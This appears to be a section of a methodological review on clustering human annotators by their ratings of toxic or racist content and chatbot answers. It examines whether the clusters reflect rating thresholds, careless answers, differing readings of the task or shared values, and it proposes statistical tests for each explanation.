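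A value can also have little effect on how people rate most items. Suppose one extra point on purity raises offensiveness ratings by 0.5 points for a tenth of comments and has no effect on the rest. The average increase is then 0.05 points, the same as the actual figure for purity. Clusters based on all the comments would mostly reflect other differences between people, even though purity matters a good deal for some comments.

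The relevant comments aren't easy to pick out in advance. Davani and colleagues used a classifier to select comments with moral language, which made up about a tenth of their dataset, and raters from different regions disagreed less about these than about the rest. They disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation.

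## What does a cluster that matches no group represent?

A cluster can predict its members' later ratings and still match no recorded group, as the DICES clusters do. The members may share values that the demographic questions didn't cover, but five other explanations need to be ruled out first.

| What the members may share | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating style | Remove each rater's mean, or fit a personal threshold, and cluster again | The clusters disappear |
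| A reading of the task | Ask for reasons, then replace the question with more specific ones | Members give similar definitions, and the clusters merge when the question is specific |
| An unrecorded attribute, or a combination of attributes | Record more attributes, add interactions between them, and predict the clusters of new raters | The predictions improve |
| Careless rating | Show some items twice, and cluster two halves of each person's ratings separately | Members contradict their own labels and change clusters between halves |
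| The items they received | Compare raters only on items they all rated | The clusters disappear |
| Values | Use the clusters to predict ratings on a new subject, after removing rating style | The clusters still predict which texts members object to |

Several explanations can apply to one cluster. A cluster of strict raters might contain some people who define toxicity broadly and others who saw worse comments.

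### The same ranking with different yes-rates

Suppose five texts have severities from 1 to 5. One rater calls a text toxic if its severity is above 2.5, and another only if it is above 4.5.

| Severity of text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2.5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 60% |
| Threshold 4.5 | No | No | No | No | Yes | 20% |

The raters disagree on two of the five texts, and their Cohen's kappa is only 0.29, so an algorithm that clusters people by agreement could easily separate them. But they rank the texts identically, so they would give the same answers if asked which text was worse in each of the ten possible pairs. Baseline differences between PRISM raters likewise do not affect which chatbot answer a rater is predicted to prefer.

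Subtracting each person's mean removes a constant difference between two people's scores, but it works less well for yes/no labels. Subtracting the means of 0.6 and 0.2 from two raters' labels still leaves a correlation of only 0.41 between them.

The direction of the disagreements is more informative. If two people differ only in their thresholds, the one with the lower threshold will sometimes say yes alone, but the other never will. Let c be the share of texts to which only the person with the lower yes-rate says yes. Then

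$$c = \frac{\text{share of texts they disagree on} - \text{gap in yes-rates}}{2}$$

In the example, c is (0.4 − 0.4)/2, or zero.

A similar case appears in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026). A new rater marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two experienced raters marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The published agreement scores imply that the new rater disagreed with each of them on about 45% of items. By the formula, each experienced rater saw stigma where the new one didn't in only 1% to 5% of items, compared with 8% to 10% if their labels had been unrelated. A lower threshold or a broader definition of stigma could therefore account for most of the disagreement, because either would add stigmatising labels without removing any.

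### An item-response model of racist content

To separate thresholds from other differences in a whole pool of raters, researchers can use item response theory. It was developed for exams, where the chance of a correct answer depends on both the student and the question. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, put texts in the place of students and raters in the place of questions. They presented the model at the International Conference on Computational Science (ICCS). For rater j in cluster k, it is

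$$P(j \text{ calls text } i \text{ racist}) = \Phi(\lambda_j \theta_{ik} - \gamma_j)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. θ_ik is the severity of text i as the raters in cluster k perceive it, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. γ_j is rater j's threshold, and λ_j measures how closely j's answers follow severity. Rater j is equally likely to say yes or no when severity equals γ_j/λ_j. The model infers the number of clusters from the data and assigns each rater to exactly one of them.

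Ten people each judged whether 3,000 social media comments about immigration were racist. All ten judged the same 5.2% of the comments racist and the same 23.8% not racist. One person called 13% of the comments racist, and another called 53% racist.

The model produced a cluster of six raters and a cluster of four. Rating style doesn't explain the division, because both clusters contain people with high and low thresholds. In the larger cluster, one rater reaches a 50% chance of saying yes at 1.4 standard deviations above average severity, and another at about average severity. In the smaller cluster, thresholds range from slightly below average to 1.1 standard deviations above average.

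The two clusters' severity scores correlate at 0.60. If the scores follow bell curves, about 30% of comments are more severe than average for one cluster and less severe than average for the other. Cucco and colleagues compared the most distinctive words in the comments on which the clusters agreed and disagreed. Comments that both clusters saw as racist contained offensive language and stereotypes, while comments that neither saw as racist resembled neutral news reports. Comments on which the clusters disagreed used more political terms and gave personal opinions about the news. Cucco and colleagues suggest that the boundary between legitimate opinion and racism is contested in these comments.

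The raters had similar demographic backgrounds, so the usual group labels are unlikely to explain the clusters. All ten rated the same comments, so different items can't explain them. The model assumes that every answer is a genuine judgment. A rater who answered at random throughout would have a λ near zero, but the lowest value was 1.20, so none of the ten appears to have done this.

Still, there were only ten people. Cucco and colleagues report that the model fits better when the clusters' severity scores can be correlated, but they don't report how well a single cluster would fit. The model also has to assign raters to one of the two clusters even when their views fall between them.

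### Clusters as predictors on 40 datasets

Clusters may improve predictions simply because they pool data from several people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate-speech labels in 18 languages. In 25 of them, the same few people labelled every text, so each person counted as a separate cluster. Only the other 15 datasets provide evidence about clustering.

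Belay and colleagues measured the agreement between each pair of raters and used k-means to group the raters into three clusters (five for one dataset). In the simplest version, they trained a separate model on each cluster's majority labels and combined the models' predictions by vote. This gave an average macro F1 of about 61, compared with 52 for a vote among models of individual raters and 53 for one model trained on everyone's majority labels. The cluster-based vote beat each alternative on 11 of the 15 datasets.

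But the score measures how well the vote matches the majority label of all raters. It doesn't show whether a cluster predicts its members' held-out ratings, which is what a preference type should do. A cluster with unusual views could help predict its members' ratings even if it lost every vote.

Pooling labels may explain why the cluster models outperformed individual models. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of the 11 raters supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, which is too few to train a model well. Random clusters would also pool labels, but Belay and colleagues did not test any.

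The clusters' lead over the majority-label model is partly due to that model's weak results on three datasets, where it scored almost exactly what it would have by giving every text the most common label. Without those three datasets, the clusters' average lead falls from about 9 points to 4.

### How consistently people repeat their labels

A person whose ratings change at random can't belong to a stable type. Having people rate the same items twice measures this directly, and the results vary a lot between tasks. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person assigned topics to news articles twice, and the two sets of labels agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the overall similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. Their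 repeat ratings were identical in 16 of 24 cases and differed by one point in the other eight.

People were much less consistent when they repeated their ratings for some of the error tags in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026). For Italian descriptions of video clips, kappa between the first and second attempt was 0.66 for inappropriate English wording but only 0.19 for a missing name. Whether a name is missing has little to do with values, so the low kappa suggests that people overlooked missing names.

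For choices between chatbot answers, the best comparison is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% for answers they had first called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better. Suppose each person has a fixed preference for every pair and chooses against it with probability e, independently each time. Then

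$$P(\text{same choice twice}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

and a value of 0.68 gives e = 0.2. Even a model that knew everyone's fixed preferences would predict only 80% of their individual choices. This estimate is rough, because there were only ten people and they could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change.

Consistency matters for clustering because, by the same formula, two people with identical preferences would agree on only 68% of pairs, while two with opposite preferences would still agree on 32%.

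A useful check is therefore whether people agree with themselves more than with others. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), the average rank correlation was 0.79 between a person's first and second scores and 0.67 between different people's scores. So inconsistency within each person accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between 0.67 and a perfect correlation, leaving about a third for lasting differences between people.

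For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored how subjective texts were and later rescored some of them, including texts on which they had strongly disagreed. Their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. Clusters based on the first scores might not have reappeared in the second.

### Careless raters and minority views

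Raters sometimes contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They argue that people often have no real preference about such content. But PRISM raters saw several answers to their opening prompt side by side, so a score may also depend on the alternatives. In PluriHarms, people gave prompts with equivalent meanings harm ratings more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases.

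Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so a cluster of inconsistent raters could easily match no group. Such a cluster might also look like lenient people, because more inconsistent raters gave lower harm ratings on average (r = −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues treat this correlation as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. Part of it may come from the scale, though, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

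To test whether a cluster reflects careless answers, researchers can split each person's ratings into two random halves, cluster the halves separately, and compare the results with the adjusted Rand index. If the clusters come from random answers, the index should be close to zero. This test won't detect somebody who clicks "yes" on every item, because that pattern appears in both halves. Response times and items with obvious answers are better ways to find such people.

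A high index doesn't prove that the clusters reflect values either, because a person's threshold usually appears in both halves, as does any lasting effect of having received more severe texts.

Agreement with other raters is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) used CrowdTruth to score each rater's quality by how much they agreed with others. Removing low-scoring raters raised agreement on nearly every measure, as they expected, since the scores are based on agreement. A rater who gives the same answer to a repeated item 90% of the time, but agrees with others only 40% of the time, is more likely to have a minority view than to be careless.

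### Different readings and different items

Raters can answer consistently while interpreting the question differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each could repeat their own ratings perfectly in a retest.

Researchers can address this ambiguity by asking raters about each meaning separately. If raters agree on which answer is more informative and which is more supportive, but disagree on which is more helpful, they see the answers the same way and differ on what "helpful" means or which quality matters more. Giving everyone the same precise definition can distinguish these explanations. If the clusters then merge, the original wording caused them.

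Written reasons, such as those in Community Alignment, can also help show what a cluster represents. Whoever sorts the reasons into categories shouldn't know which cluster each one came from. Reasons are still imperfect evidence, because people may make them up after choosing.

Raters can read a task differently even when its guidelines are clear. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) used seven datasets to test models that take a rater's identity as input. Adding identity raised the score from 68.5 to 76.5 for hate speech on the social network Gab, where the guidelines discourage subjective answers. The gain was only 0.4 points for Arabic misogyny data, where the guidelines encourage subjective answers. However, the Gab raters supplied about 4,800 labels each and the Arabic raters 943, and the study found that the number of labels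 per rater was the most important factor in these models' performance.

When raters receive different items, clusters can form even if everyone has the same threshold. A rater with a threshold of 2.5 says yes to 40% of texts with severities 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, but to 80% of texts with severities 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. An item-response model can correct for this if enough raters have labelled texts from both sets, but the separate EXIST blocks don't have enough such raters.

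### Unrecorded attributes and combinations

A cluster may match a group that nobody asked about, such as people who have worked as content moderators, or a combination of attributes that can't be seen by checking each one separately. Pandita and colleagues split political groups by gender in VOICED, a set of offensiveness ratings of comments on cable news videos. They measured how well each group's most common answer agreed with the most common answer among everyone else. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Democratic women scored 0.09, compared with 0.32 for all Democrats and 0.41 for all women.

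In VOICED, being both a Democrat and a woman thus seems to matter much more than either attribute alone. But in a sample of the Kumar data, the figure was 0.33 for Democratic women and 0.29 for all Democrats. The difference in VOICED may be specific to comments about cable news, or to the few Democratic women who rated them.

A model with many attributes and interactions could also "explain" the clusters by identifying individual raters, the problem that *Beyond Demographics* found with group labels. Researchers should therefore choose the extra attributes in advance, fit the model on one set of raters, and check whether it predicts the clusters of another set. This test can confirm that a particular attribute helps explain the clusters, but if it fails, an attribute the researchers didn't include could still be responsible.

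### Testing for shared values

Ruling out all the other explanations doesn't establish that a cluster reflects values. That claim needs a successful prediction of its own, which could be tested by comparing the clusters with people's stated values or by checking whether the clusters transfer to a new subject.

Researchers could test whether clusters transfer by clustering people on their ratings of comments about race and then having the same people rate comments about religion. A strict rater is probably strict about both topics, so predicting how many comments a person objects to isn't enough. The clusters should predict which comments about religion a person objects to, given that person's total, and do so better than random clusters of the same size.

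The new subject has to involve the same value. People who object to racist comments because of their beliefs about racism may not agree about swearing, so if their cluster failed to predict ratings of swearing, that wouldn't show that its members lacked shared values. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a related check of whether a person takes consistent positions on different items that involve the same value. The DICES clusters predicted ratings of other conversations from the same dataset, which is an easier test.

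### Why a name doesn't validate a cluster

Researchers often name a cluster after its typical answers, for example by calling it "protective of minorities". The name fits those answers because it came from them, so the fit adds no evidence that the cluster's members share that value.

However raters are divided, each cluster will have some typical answers. If a researcher randomly splits 100 people into two equal clusters and compares their answers to 150 yes/no items, each of which half of all people would answer "yes", the yes-rates on the item that separates the clusters most will differ by about 29 percentage points on average, by chance alone. A researcher could easily name a cluster based on a few such items. The differences are even larger when an algorithm chooses the clusters to be as different as possible.

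Even when a difference between raters is real, several names may fit it. In the example with five texts, the raters disagree about the texts with severities 3 and 4. If both texts happen to criticise immigration policy, someone might call the second rater "tolerant of anti-immigrant views", although the two raters differ only in their thresholds. The value profile from DICES quoted earlier mentions both a high tolerance for offensive language, which is an attitude, and a narrow definition of toxicity, which is a reading of the task. Both predict few yes answers.

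Cucco and colleagues' word comparisons have a similar limitation, because they describe the comments that the clusters disagree about, not the raters. Political terms were common both in comments that only the larger cluster saw as racist and in comments that only the smaller cluster did, so these terms don't show what either cluster objects to.

A researcher could test a cluster's name by giving it to people who haven't seen the ratings and asking them to predict which new texts the cluster will mark more often than other raters do. If their predictions are just as accurate with a vague name or another cluster's name, the original name doesn't describe anything specific to that cluster.

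### What group labels are still needed for

Types inferred from ratings can't show who is missing from a pool of raters. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and 30% of its members share a type that is absent elsewhere. A random pool of 100 people will contain one or two people of this type, too few to form a cluster. With group labels, a developer can see that the pool has only about five members of the group and recruit more. Pandita and colleagues make a related point about coded insults, which may target a marginalised group in a way that most other people don't notice.

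Developers also need group labels to check whether a model built on types works worse for some groups. Suppose the model predicts 80% of ratings correctly for a common type and 60% for a rare one. If 90% of group A and 60% of group B belong to the common type, the model will be right 78% of the time for group A and 72% for group B. Group B gets less accurate predictions even though the developer never used group labels. To reliably detect a gap of about this size, a developer needs roughly a thousand held-out ratings per group, and more if each person supplies many of them.

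The same check should cover the removal of "bad" raters, because it can change who is represented. In Pandita and colleagues' sample of the Kumar data, their quality filter removed 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats and 2 Independents. If the three groups were equally large, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 200 samples. Before the filter, Republicans agreed with one another less than members of the other groups did (alpha of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Democrats and 0.29 for Independents). Afterwards, they agreed slightly more (0.31, compared with 0.29 for both other groups). On VOICED, the same filter removed nearly equal numbers from each group, so a developer has to repeat the check for every dataset.
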